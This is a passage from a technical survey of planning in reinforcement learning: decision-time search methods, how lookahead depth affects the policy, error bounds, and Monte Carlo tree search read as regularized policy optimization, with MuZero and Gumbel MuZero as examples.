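2. In the model, run the copied actor from the current state 128 times, for three steps each, and save the imagined transitions.
3. Update the copied critic 16 times on batches of saved transitions. Each update moves Q(z,a) towards r + γQ(z′,a′), where a′ is an action that the copied actor would now choose in z′.
4. Update the copied actor 4 times, so that it favours actions the critic values more highly. A small bonus for randomness encourages it to keep trying alternatives.
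5. Do steps 2 to 4 eight times in all, then choose an action with the copied actor.

One decision therefore involves 3,072 imagined transitions, 128 critic updates and 32 actor updates. At the next decision, the agent starts again from new copies of the stored networks. The stored networks and the model learn only from real experience, so the extra training at each decision affects them only through the actions the agent takes and the data it collects. Gao and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 system by Majumdar and others, which also simulates from the current state but updates its permanent networks. That system is a modern form of the Dyna variant described above.

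AMBI takes its model design and its training procedure for the stored networks from TD-MPC2, a 2024 method, so comparing the two mainly compares how they search. TD-MPC2 samples many short action sequences in the model, scores them with the help of a critic, and uses the scores to guide further sampling. Gao and colleagues tested AMBI on seven tasks in which a simulated dog or humanoid has to balance or move, and on four tasks with a robot arm. By the end of training, AMBI was better than TD-MPC2 at making the humanoid walk and run, but TD-MPC2 did better overall on the robot arm tasks, with the largest gap on an assembly task. The results for AMBI are averages over only three training runs per task, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

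Gao and colleagues also tested which part of the search matters by changing one search setting at a time in one agent that had learned to make the humanoid walk. The number of critic updates had the largest effect. When they left the copied critic fixed and trained only the actor, the agent did little better than with its stored policy. The number of actor updates and the length of the simulations mattered less, and fewer than eight rounds gave most of the gain.

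Policy iteration suggests a reason for this. The stored actor has already trained against the stored critic, so training it further against the same critic improves it little. Updating the critic evaluates the new policy, which makes further improvement possible. Similarly, in the three-state example, the agent in A keeps stopping until it revalues B. On this reading, AMBI does more than one step of policy iteration at each decision, although its steps are approximate and cover only states near the current one. The experiment used one trained agent on one task, with ten episodes per setting, so the pattern may not be general.

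AMBI's objective and computation are local, and its result is temporary. It does not penalise moving away from the stored policy, but in practice it starts from that policy and makes only 32 actor updates. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss useful behaviour that the stored policy rarely produces. The table compares AMBI with the other methods.

| Method | Local objective | Local computation | When the agent discards the result | Penalty for large changes |
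|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | no | no | never | no |
| Dyna, simulating from the current state | no | yes | never | no |
| MPO | no | no | never | yes |
| Rollout | yes | yes | after each move | no |
| Dyna-2, temporary weights | yes | yes | after each game | no |
| AMBI, copied networks | yes | yes | after each move | no |

### Search inside a stored policy

In all these methods, a programmer wrote the search procedure, so it is easy to distinguish the search from the stored policy. A network can also learn to search without a hand-written procedure. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent trained on 250 million moves with no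 model to query and no search procedure. Its recurrent network keeps an internal state from one step to the next and updates this state three times before each move.

Since there was no explicit model, Bush and colleagues defined planning by behavior: an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the plans influence its actions. They looked for plans in the form of two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

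To look for these facts, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Each main probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for one square. These probes predicted the agent's future moves and pushes far better than similar probes given the board itself. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

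The predictions also changed as the network computed. In some puzzles, the network first represented an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. It seemed to extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps at the start of a puzzle, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate during the wait. Waiting also helped the agent solve more puzzles, but this benefit appeared reliably only once training had produced clear internal representations of the plan.

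A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity directly. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long route, where the agent would normally take the short one. Then they added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. The agent solved the puzzle by the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. In similar puzzles about where to push a box, the success rate was 56 to 81%. With random patterns of similar size, the rates were 28 to 34% and 4 to 32%, respectively.

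These interventions are good evidence that the internal plans guide the agent's behaviour. The evidence that the network evaluates alternatives is weaker, because it comes mostly from examples in which a plan changed after running into an obstacle. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks learn to plan in general.

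By Moerland and colleagues' definitions, the Sokoban agent is clearly model-free, because it has a permanent policy for all states and no model. Yet its internal plan is specific to the current board, and the network revises that plan during play while its weights stay the same. This is possible because using a stored policy can take a lot of computation. A policy stored in a table only requires a lookup, but a network passes its input through several layers, in this case several times per move, and training can turn those passes into a search if searching earns more reward. An agent may therefore play better with more computation time even if nobody gave it a model or a search procedure.

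## How far a deeper search improves the policy

A rollout compares alternatives only for the first action and then follows the base policy, so in the three-state example the agent in A never finds the reward of 10. A deeper search also compares alternatives for later actions. Its lookahead depth h is the number of successive actions for which it compares alternatives before using a terminal value v̂. Rollout is the case h = 1, with the base policy's value as the terminal value.

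### Depth and value iteration

An exhaustive search of depth h looks for the choices that maximise

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r_(h−1) + γ^h v̂(s_h) ]

Each choice can depend on the state the agent has reached by then, so the search avoids the weakness of fixed plans in model predictive control.

The maximum is easiest to compute backwards. In a state with one action left before the search stops, the best the agent can expect is max_a Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ v̂(s′) ]. This is the value-iteration update, applied to v̂. Write Tv for the values that one round of value iteration produces from v. States with one action left then have the value Tv̂, states with two actions left have T²v̂, and the states just after the first action have T^(h−1)v̂. The search therefore picks

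argmax_a Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ (T^(h−1)v̂)(s′) ]

A search of depth h acts greedily with respect to the value function obtained by applying h−1 rounds of value iteration to the terminal value. *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) bases its analysis of deep lookahead on this identity.

In the three-state example, take the values of the always-stop policy as the terminal value.

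| Depth | A, B, C after h−1 rounds | Totals in A (stop, go) | Search policy in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 0 | 4, 3 | stop, stop, go |
| 2 | 4, 3, 10 | 4, 3 | stop, go, go |
| 3 | 4, 10, 10 | 4, 10 | go, go, go |

At depths 1 and 2, the agent still stops in A. At depth 3, the search covers all three moves and finds the 10.

If the terminal value is the base policy's own value v_π, the search policy is at least as good as the base policy at any depth. The proof by Efroni and colleagues extends the one for the policy improvement theorem. A round of value iteration cannot lower v_π, because the best action is worth at least as much as the average action under π. Further rounds cannot lower the values either, since higher values going in give higher values coming out. So if w = T^(h−1)v_π, then w ≥ v_π and Tw ≥ w. The search policy π_h is greedy with respect to w, which means that

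w(s) ≤ (Tw)(s) = E_π_h[ r₀ + γ w(s₁) | s₀ = s ]

Repeatedly replacing w(s₁) with something at least as large gives v_π_h ≥ Tw ≥ w ≥ v_π. (Tw)(s) is the total that the search calculates for its chosen action, so the first inequality means that the agent earns at least that much on average.

A deeper search can do worse than a shallower one. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path passes ten coins worth 1 each, which the agent can pick up, and gives a reward of 1 at the end. The right path leads to a single bag worth 3, which the agent can also pick up. The base policy goes left and never picks anything up. A depth-1 search counts neither the coins nor the bag, so it rates left at 1 and right at 0. It goes left, which happens to be the better path, and earns 11 because it searches again at each step and collects every coin. A depth-2 search includes one pick-up on each path, so it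 rates left at 2 and right at 3. It goes right and earns 3. Both searches beat the base policy, which earns 1.

### A bound on the lost value

The terminal value is usually a learned estimate and not the exact value of any policy. Let ε be its largest error, measured against the optimal values v∗. The search policy then loses at most

v∗(s) − v_π_h(s) ≤ 2γ^h ε / (1−γ)

*TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), a paper on control with learned models, quotes this bound for h = 1. The general case follows because each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. After h−1 rounds, the error is at most γ^(h−1)ε. The search discounts the next state's value once more, so its estimate for each action is off by at most γ^h ε. At worst, the estimate is too low by that amount for the best action and too high by the same amount for another, so the chosen action is worse than the best by 2γ^h ε. The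 agent could lose this much at every decision, and summing the discounted losses gives the factor 1/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is 18 at depth 1, 14.6 at depth 3, 7.0 at depth 10 and 0.19 at depth 44. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound gives no information at depths below 7. Making the terminal value ten times as accurate lowers the bound as much as searching 22 steps deeper.

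For problems with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, Bertsekas notes that a long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy whatever the error in the terminal value. In each state, the optimal actions are better than all others by some fixed margin. Once γ^h ε falls below half the smallest such margin, the search always picks an optimal action.

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) derives a bound with 1−γ^h in the denominator instead of 1−γ. With an exact model and an exact search, the bound is 2γ^h ε/(1−γ^h), or about 1.1 instead of 7.0 at depth 10. It applies to an agent that carries out all h steps of its plan before planning again, and so uses the terminal value only once every h steps. An agent that replans at every step could keep heading for a state whose terminal value is too high, then switch to another before reaching it. Replanning at every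 step still has advantages, such as correcting for errors in the model, and both bounds describe only worst cases.

### Lookahead as a Newton step

In the bound, a deeper search helps by shrinking errors. Bertsekas gives a different explanation for why search often helps so much. He views the greedy choice at the end as a step of Newton's method for solving equations. A problem with a single state is enough to illustrate this.

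Suppose a firm can run a machine hard or gently each day. Run hard, the machine earns 3 a day and has a 50% chance of surviving to the next day. Run gently, it earns 1 and has a 90% chance. There is no discounting, and a broken machine is worth nothing. Always running it hard is worth 6 in total, and always running it gently is worth 10. If v is the value of a working machine, Bellman's equation is

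v = max( 3 + 0.5v, 1 + 0.9v )

With v on the horizontal axis and the right-hand side on the vertical axis, each of the two policies is a straight line. The maximum follows the "hard" line up to v = 5 and the steeper "gentle" line after that, so it bends upward there. The hard line crosses the diagonal, where the two axes have equal values, at 6, and the gentle line crosses it at 10. These are the values of the two policies. The maximum crosses the diagonal only at 10, which is the solution.

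Newton's method follows the tangent to the curve at the current guess until it meets the diagonal. From a guess of 0, the tangent is the hard line, which leads to 6. From 6, the tangent is the gentle line, which leads to 10. So a Newton step starts from a terminal value and ends at the true value of the policy that is greedy with respect to that terminal value. Value iteration instead moves up to the curve and then across to the diagonal. From 0, it goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.725, and approaches 10 slowly.

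Bertsekas (2021) shows in *Lessons from AlphaZero for Optimal, Model Predictive, and Adaptive Control* that the same construction works with any number of states. Each policy gives a linear equation for its values, and the greedy policy's equation touches Bellman's equation at the terminal value. A search of depth h takes h−1 steps of value iteration, then one Newton step. With a terminal value of 0, the firm runs the machine hard if it searches to depth 1, 2 or 3. At depth 4, the Newton step starts from 5.25, which is past the bend, so the firm runs the machine gently. The search calculates a total of 5.725, but the policy it produces is worth 10.

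Two rounds of policy improvement reach "gently" sooner than a deeper search does. A depth-1 search from 0 produces the policy of running the machine hard, and a rollout with that base policy already chooses "gently". Bertsekas says more generally that a second Newton step is much more powerful than a second step of lookahead if the starting point is good enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly states that depth helps through "repeated contraction, not through repeated Newton steps".

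Between a plain rollout and an exhaustive search, extra depth adds rounds of value iteration, but there is still only one step of policy improvement. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes search in a common way, as a scale from one step of policy iteration, for a plain rollout, to complete policy iteration, for an exhaustive search. This scale is right only at its ends, because an exhaustive search of the whole problem finds the optimal action.

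### What the Newton step guarantees

Near a solution, Newton's method typically converges very fast, with each new error roughly proportional to the square of the last. For search, this suggests that a fairly accurate terminal value should give a policy very close to optimal. In the machine example, any terminal value above 5 leads to the optimal policy, so a value that is 4.9 too low causes no loss. For that error, the worst-case bound, with the survival probability of 0.9 in place of γ, would allow a loss of 88. But a value that is 5.1 too low causes a loss of 4, because it is on the wrong side of the bend.

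The fast convergence holds only near the solution, and a designer cannot determine from the theory whether a particular terminal value is near enough. In the 2021 work, Bertsekas calls the fast relation between error and loss "a plausible result, which likely holds under appropriate conditions" for specific types of problem. In his 2024 paper, he says that when lookahead performs poorly despite a correct model, the usual reason is that the terminal value is too far from the solution.

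His standard illustration is a controller that has to bring a number x to zero. Suppose x doubles at every step unless the controller adds a correction u, so that the next x is 2x + u, and each step costs x² + u². The lowest possible total cost from x is about 4.236x². With a terminal cost of zero, the results depend heavily on depth:

| Depth | Correction u | Next x | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
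| 1 | 0 | 2x | infinite |
| 2 | −x | x | infinite |
| 3 | −1.5x | 0.5x | 4.333x² |
| 4 | −1.6x | 0.4x | 4.238x² |

At depth 1, correcting x does not lower the cost that the search computes, so x grows without bound. At depth 2, the search corrects x just enough to hold it where it is. At depth 3, the cost is within 2.3% of the optimum. Bertsekas concludes that the Newton step largely determines the quality of play and that off-line training is secondary. The controller example supports only part of that conclusion, because the same Newton step gives an infinite cost or a nearly optimal one depending on where it starts, and better training is one way to improve the starting point.

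In this account, only the choice of the first action is the Newton step, and the later steps improve its starting point. Bertsekas therefore recommends comparing the first actions exactly and simplifying the rest, for example by replacing random events after the first step with typical values. Experiments that he and Castañon published in 1998 supported this shortcut. He also warns against discarding first actions too early to save time.

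### The cost of depth

With A actions in each state, an exhaustive search to depth h compares A^h sequences, even if every outcome is certain. If outcomes are random and the search samples M of them for each action, the work grows as (MA)^h (Protopapas and Barakat, 2024, *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead*). At γ = 0.9, searching seven steps deeper roughly halves the error bound, but with ten actions it also multiplies the number of sequences by ten million.

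The work grows more slowly with search depth h if the problem has few states. A search tree evaluates a state again each time a different path leads to it, whereas a table needs only one entry per state. The program can run h−1 rounds of value iteration over the table, so the work grows only in proportion to h.

Even so, an intermediate depth is usually best. Efroni and colleagues ran policy iteration with a depth-h search as its improvement step. Each round multiplies the largest gap to the optimal values by at most γ^h, so a deeper search needs fewer rounds but more computation in each. They tested this on square grids with 25 to 40 cells per side, where one random cell held a large reward, and counted the model queries needed to converge. An intermediate depth needed the fewest queries, and the best depth grew slowly with the size of the grid. These results were averages of only five runs,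 but Protopapas and Barakat also found intermediate depths best in one of their harder tests.

A program can also search deeper from some states than from others. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) notes that the guaranteed speed of policy iteration depends on the state whose value improves most slowly. In one of its examples, searching more than one step ahead from only h states gives the same speed as searching h steps ahead from every state. The h states are hard to find, so the paper proposes choosing them during the run by how quickly their values are improving.

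Exhaustive search is infeasible in large problems, so programs sample some of the possible action sequences. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) use a simple calculation to show how badly this can perform. An agent starts at the beginning of a chain of states. One action moves it forward, and all others send it to a dead end it can never leave. The only reward is at the end of the chain. The agent has a perfect model and a perfect terminal value. It samples m action sequences of length n at random and follows the best one.

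Only one of the A^n possible sequences stays on the chain. A random sequence misses it with probability 1−A^(−n), so the chance that at least one of m samples finds it is

1 − (1−A^(−n))^m

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, this gives:

| Depth n | Possible sequences | Chance of finding the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.99996 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.010 |
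| 10 | 10 billion | about 10⁻⁷ |

At depth 3, the agent could have tried all 1,000 sequences with the same amount of computation and been certain to succeed. Random sampling fails 37% of the time because it repeats some sequences and misses others. At depth 10, no realistic number of samples would be enough.

The example is deliberately extreme. Chang and colleagues note that the agent could avoid the failure by acting directly on its value function, since a one-step comparison would identify the right action. Searching deeper here only makes the agent ignore good information it already has. This is consistent with the error bound, which assumes the search finds the true maximum. The bound in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* has a separate term for how far a search falls short of the best plan, and in the chain that term outweighs all the others.

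Sampling from a reasonable policy helps a lot. If each sampled action is right with probability 0.5, rather than 0.1 as in random sampling, the chance of success at depth 10 is 0.62, about the same as for random sampling at depth 3. Chang and colleagues caution that guided search still struggles at longer horizons if the policy is poor or the task requires a precise sequence of actions. They see this as one reason why agents with learned models often look only three steps ahead. Another is that model errors add up, although their experiments suggest that errors in the value function matter more.

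### Small steps towards a deep search

So far, the agent has followed the search policy at every decision. Many learning algorithms instead move a policy only part of the way towards a better one, because large changes based on noisy estimates can be harmful. If the better policy comes from a one-step search, any such partial step is safe. Suppose the new policy follows the greedy policy π′ with probability α and the base policy π otherwise. In each state, the average action value under π is then

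(1−α) v_π(s) + α q_π(s,π′(s)) ≥ v_π(s)

This is the condition of the policy improvement theorem, so the mixture is at least as good as π.

*Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) shows that the argument fails for deeper searches. A deep search may choose an action that is worse than the base policy's choice unless the agent also follows the rest of the plan. In the three-state example, the depth-3 search chooses "go" in A to get the 10. But if the agent then returns to the base policy, it stops in B and gets 3, less than the 4 it would have got for stopping in A.

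Suppose the agent follows the depth-3 policy with probability α in every state and stops otherwise. The values are

v(C) = 10α

v(B) = 3(1−α) + α v(C)

v(A) = 4(1−α) + α v(B)

| Weight α | Value of C | Value of B | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.88 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 3.70 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 5.8 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A step of α = 0.1 towards an optimal policy lowers the value of A from 4 to 3.88. The value returns to 4 at α = 0.5 and exceeds it only for larger steps. Small steps lower the value because the agent gives up the safe 4 much more often than it reaches the 10. Reaching the 10 takes three "go" actions in a row, which happens with probability α³, or once in 1,000 episodes at α = 0.1. The α = 0.1 results also apply to an agent that runs the depth-3 search at a random tenth of its decisions and follows its base policy at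 the rest.

The break-even weight depends on the problem. Efroni and colleagues prove that, for any depth above 1, only a full step (α = 1) guarantees an improvement in every problem. In their counterexample, a tightrope walker can stay on the ground for zero reward or try to cross, but falls if they hesitate halfway. Even with α = 0.9, trying to cross is a mistake if the penalty for falling is more than nine times the reward for reaching the other side.

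They also propose a cautious update. The agent moves towards the deep search's action only if q_π for that action is at least v_π(s), and otherwise moves towards the one-step greedy action. Every partial step then again gives a policy at least as good as π. However, the agent ignores the deep search's action when the benefit of that action depends on following a longer plan. In the three-state example, the cautious update would at first change the policy only at C, as an ordinary round of policy iteration does.

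Protopapas and Barakat later showed that gradual updates can keep the fast convergence of deep search. In one version of their algorithm, the new probability of an action is proportional to its old probability times exp(η Q_h(s,a)), where Q_h is the action value from the depth-h search and η is the step size. Each round then multiplies the gap to the optimal values by about γ^h. The result requires η to be large enough for the current distance between the policy and the search's choice, so it doesn't cover small steps.

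A related problem arises when a program updates its value estimates after a deep search. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a common way of doing this is not guaranteed to converge. In the three-state example, suppose the program finds the depth-3 policy but then updates each state's estimate using the old estimate for the next state. The estimate for A falls from 4 to 3, and the estimate for B from 3 to 0, although the search has just found that both are worth 10. Their remedy is to use the values that the search calculated along its best path. A stored policy that learns from a deep search can have the same problem if it learns the first move of a plan before the later moves that make it worthwhile.

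## Tree search as a policy update held close to a learned policy

An exhaustive search soon requires too much computation, and a random search mostly explores bad sequences of actions. Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one path at a time, using the results so far to choose which path to explore next. AlphaZero and its successor MuZero combine this search with a neural network trained on earlier games. For any state s, the network gives a value estimate v̂(s) and a prior P(a|s). The prior is the stored policy's probability for each action a, and the search uses it as its base policy.

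### One simulation

AlphaZero computes the next position from the rules of the game. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, uses a learned model instead. The model turns the current observation, such as an image of the screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. From a hidden state and an action, it predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The hidden states don't have to describe the board or the screen, because the model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies.

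The root of the tree is the current state, and each branch is an action. For every action in every state of the tree, the program stores the prior P(a|s), the number of visits n(s,a) and an average value Q(s,a). One simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the root, the program repeatedly takes the action with the highest score Q(s,a) + c P(a|s) √N(s) / (1 + n(s,a)), where N(s) is the total number of visits to all actions in s. It stops when it takes an action that it has not tried before in that state.
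2. Expansion: the model predicts the reward and the next state for that action, and the program adds the new state to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the network gives a prior and a value estimate for the new state. This estimate takes the place of a rollout to the end of the game.
4. Backup: for each action on the path, the program adds up the discounted rewards from there to the new state, plus the new state's discounted value. It includes this total in the average Q(s,a) and raises n(s,a) by one.

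The scoring rule is called PUCT. Its second term is a bonus for actions that the network gives a high prior probability and the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited one move 12 times with an average value of 0.5, and a second move 4 times with an average of 0.6. With priors of 0.9 and 0.1 and c = 1.25, their scores are 0.85 and 0.70, so the next simulation tries the first move again despite its lower average.

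MuZero rescales the values in the tree to lie between 0 and 1, so the same c works for games with very different scores. Its c starts at 1.25 and rises by only about 3% over 800 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. After the last simulation, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to its visit count, or to a power of that count that favours the most visited actions.

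### What the visit counts approximate

According to Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, the designers of PUCT seem to have found it by experiment and not from first principles. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) later gave it a theoretical interpretation in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. For a state with K actions and N visits so far, they define the visit share of an action as

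π̂(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (K + N)

The formula counts one extra visit per action to avoid dividing by zero. Grill and colleagues show that the visit shares track the policy y that maximises

Σ_a y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(P, y)

The first term is the expected search value. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(P, y) = Σ_a P(a) log( P(a) / y(a) )

This divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows without limit as y(a) approaches zero for an action that the prior allows. The weight of the penalty is

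λ = c √N / (K + N)

For large N this is about c/√N, so quadrupling the number of simulations halves the weight on the prior. If λ were zero, the best y would put all its probability on the action with the highest value, as in the improvement step of policy iteration.

Let π̄ be the policy that maximises the objective. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so the objective must have the same slope in every direction y(a). Calling this common slope α, we get

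Q(a) + λ P(a) / π̄(a) = α for every action a

and therefore

π̄(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a))

α is the only number that exceeds the highest Q(a) and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bisection finds it quickly.

The PUCT score has the same form, since replacing 1 + n(a) with (K + N) π̂(a) turns it into Q(a) + λ P(a)/π̂(a). So π̄ is the policy that would make the scores of all actions equal, as Frankston and Howard (2026) point out in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*. The search moves toward equal scores because each visit to the highest-scoring action lowers that action's bonus.

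Subtracting the two expressions gives the score as

α + λ P(a) ( 1/π̂(a) − 1/π̄(a) )

The visit shares and the probabilities π̄ both add up to 1, so at least one action has a visit share no larger than its π̄(a). That action scores at least α, so the highest-scoring action does too, which means that its visit share is also no larger than its π̄(a). Every simulation therefore goes to an action whose visit share does not already exceed π̄(a).

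If π̄ stays constant during the search, this argument also limits the distance between the two policies. An action can overshoot its target by at most one visit, or 1/(K + N). An action can fall short only by as much as the other K − 1 actions together overshoot, so

max_a | π̄(a) − π̂(a) | ≤ (K − 1) / (K + N)

In a real search, π̄ changes because the search values change with every backup and λ changes with N. The bound is also loose when there are many actions. With 50 simulations, it is 0.02 for two actions and 0.25 for the 18 actions of an Atari game. For full-board Go, with 362 actions and 800 simulations, it is 0.31.

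### A case with two moves

Suppose the prior gives a familiar move probability 0.9 and an unfamiliar one 0.1, but their search values are 0 and 1. The condition that the probabilities add up to 1 is

0.9λ/α + 0.1λ/(α − 1) = 1

At λ = 1, α is 1.316, and the unfamiliar move gets a probability of 0.1/0.316, or 0.32. At λ = 0.1, α is 1.011, and the unfamiliar move gets 0.91. The strong penalty keeps the familiar move more likely even though it is clearly worse, while the weak one nearly reverses the prior.

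With c = 1.25 and two moves, λ is never above 0.44, and it falls to 0.1 after about 150 simulations. Applying the PUCT rule by hand, with the search values fixed at 0 and 1, gives the following results for the unfamiliar move.

| Simulations | λ | π̄ | Visits | Visit share π̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 43 | 0.85 |
| 800 | 0.044 | 0.96 | 769 | 0.96 |

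The visit shares still differ visibly from π̄ after 10 simulations but are close to it after 50. The gap can be larger in practice, because the program must first discover that the unfamiliar move is worth 1.

### Comparison with MPO and TRPO

Many methods that train a policy without search also limit how far each update moves the policy. MPO, the algorithm that Springenberg and colleagues built on, maximises the expected action value minus a penalty on the divergence from the old policy. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) instead caps the divergence, which has the same effect as a penalty of a suitable size. We can compare these methods with AlphaZero by treating P as the old policy and y as the new one.

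The divergence is not symmetric, so its direction matters. AlphaZero's penalty uses KL(P, y), whereas MPO's uses KL(y, P), which leads to a different formula:

y(a) ∝ P(a) exp( Q(a)/λ )

In the two-move case, MPO's formula gives the unfamiliar move a probability of 0.23 at λ = 1 and more than 0.999 at λ = 0.1, compared with 0.32 and 0.91 under AlphaZero's penalty. As λ shrinks, the probability of a worse action falls exponentially fast under MPO's formula, but only in proportion to λ under π̄. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay out with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The PUCT rule never stops selecting the worse machine, but that machine's share of simulations falls roughly as 1/√N.

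Sources disagree on the direction of the KL penalty in TRPO. Grill and colleagues write the penalty in both TRPO and MPO as KL(y, P). *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives TRPO's as KL(P, y), which matches TRPO's original definition. Under that definition, AlphaZero's penalty has the same direction as TRPO's and the opposite direction to MPO's.

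For a single state with fixed search values, π̄ exactly solves a penalised policy update, and the PUCT rule always visits the action that would raise that update's objective fastest. The share of visits each action receives only approximates π̄. Unlike tree search, which keeps separate counts for each state, TRPO and MPO must fit one network to all states.

The search values also differ from the old policy's action values. The first evaluation of an action estimates how well the old policy would do after it, but later simulations increasingly follow the better actions the search has found. Grill and colleagues describe tree search as a series of MPO-style updates, applied at every state the simulations pass through. An AlphaZero search can therefore improve later actions as well as the first, as a deep search does.

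Small steps towards a tree search are also less risky than small steps towards an exhaustive search. A tree search averages over its own simulations, so in the three-state example every simulation that stops in B lowers the value of "go" in A. Grill and colleagues note that these values slightly underestimate how well the agent will do, because states below the root get fewer simulations than they will when the agent searches from them.

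If the gains from tree search come from the form of the policy update, an agent might get them without searching a tree. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) tested this with Muesli, an agent that combines a penalised policy update with training a model. Muesli acts directly from its policy network, without deep search, and matched MuZero's performance on Atari.

### Experiments with few simulations

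Visit shares are a crude measure when there are few simulations. After five simulations, an action's share of the visits can only be a multiple of one fifth. If the fifth simulation finds an excellent move, that move still has only one visit, but its search value, and therefore π̄, changes immediately.

Grill and colleagues tested whether using π̄ directly would help. They changed a scaled-down version of MuZero to use π̄ to select actions inside the tree, to act in the real game and as the target for training the network. They kept all other settings at values tuned for ordinary MuZero, which should favour the unmodified version.

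Both versions were trained on the Atari game Ms. Pacman with different numbers of simulations per move, and the results were averaged over eight runs. With 50 simulations, the modified version did only slightly better. With 5, both did worse, but the modified version learned much faster and reached a clearly higher score. The difference mostly disappeared with 24 or more simulations.

They then tested the three changes separately. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from changing the training target. With 50, changing the target or how the agent acted made no noticeable difference, as expected from the theory when visit shares have nearly converged. Selecting actions inside the tree with π̄ still helped a little, perhaps because states deep in the tree get few simulations even when the root gets many.

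Cheetah Run, a task in which a simulated animal runs, is harder for a tree search because its actions are continuous. Grill and colleagues reduced each of its six controls to five settings and let the search choose a setting for each control separately, which left 30 options per decision. The agents saw only images. With 4 simulations, the modified version did much better than ordinary MuZero. With 50, it learned faster but ended at about the same level. When fully trained, the modified version scored 882 on Cheetah Run against MuZero's 887, but 644 against 533 on a task in which a two-legged figure runs. Each of these results comes from only three runs, so they are less reliable than the results for Ms. Pacman.

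### Gumbel MuZero

Using π̄ still leaves the problem of actions that the search never tries. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three actions whose true values are 0, 0 and 1 and whose prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling an action from the prior earns 0.2 on average. An agent that spends its only two simulations on the two most probable actions correctly finds that both are worth 0, chooses one of them and earns 0, so the search has made the policy worse.

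AlphaZero encourages variety in training by adding random noise to the prior at the root. This does not guarantee an improvement either, because noise can make a good prior worse. Danihelka and colleagues instead designed a method, Gumbel MuZero, whose basic form chooses an action as follows:

1. For each action, draw a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like distribution with a longer tail on the right.
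2. Keep the m actions with the highest g(a) + log P(a).
3. Use the simulations to find the values q(a) of these actions.
4. Of the actions kept, choose the one with the highest g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a)), where σ is any increasing function.

When g(a) is Gumbel noise, the action with the highest g(a) + log P(a) is an exact random sample from P. Keeping the top m actions is the same as drawing m actions from P one after another without repeats.

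On average, the method does at least as well as sampling an action from the prior P. Let b be the action with the highest g(a) + log P(a), and let a be the final choice. Since b was among the actions kept, a's total in step 4 must be at least as high as b's. But b has at least as high a value of g + log P, so σ(q(a)) ≥ σ(q(b)), which means q(a) ≥ q(b). The final choice is therefore never worse than b, which is a random sample from P.

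In the three-action example with m = 2, the good action is one of the two kept with probability 0.49. If σ gives enough weight to the values, the agent chooses the good action whenever it is kept, so it earns 0.49 on average instead of 0.2. The method must use the same random numbers in steps 2 and 4. Drawing new ones would count the prior twice, once when choosing the candidates and again when choosing among them.

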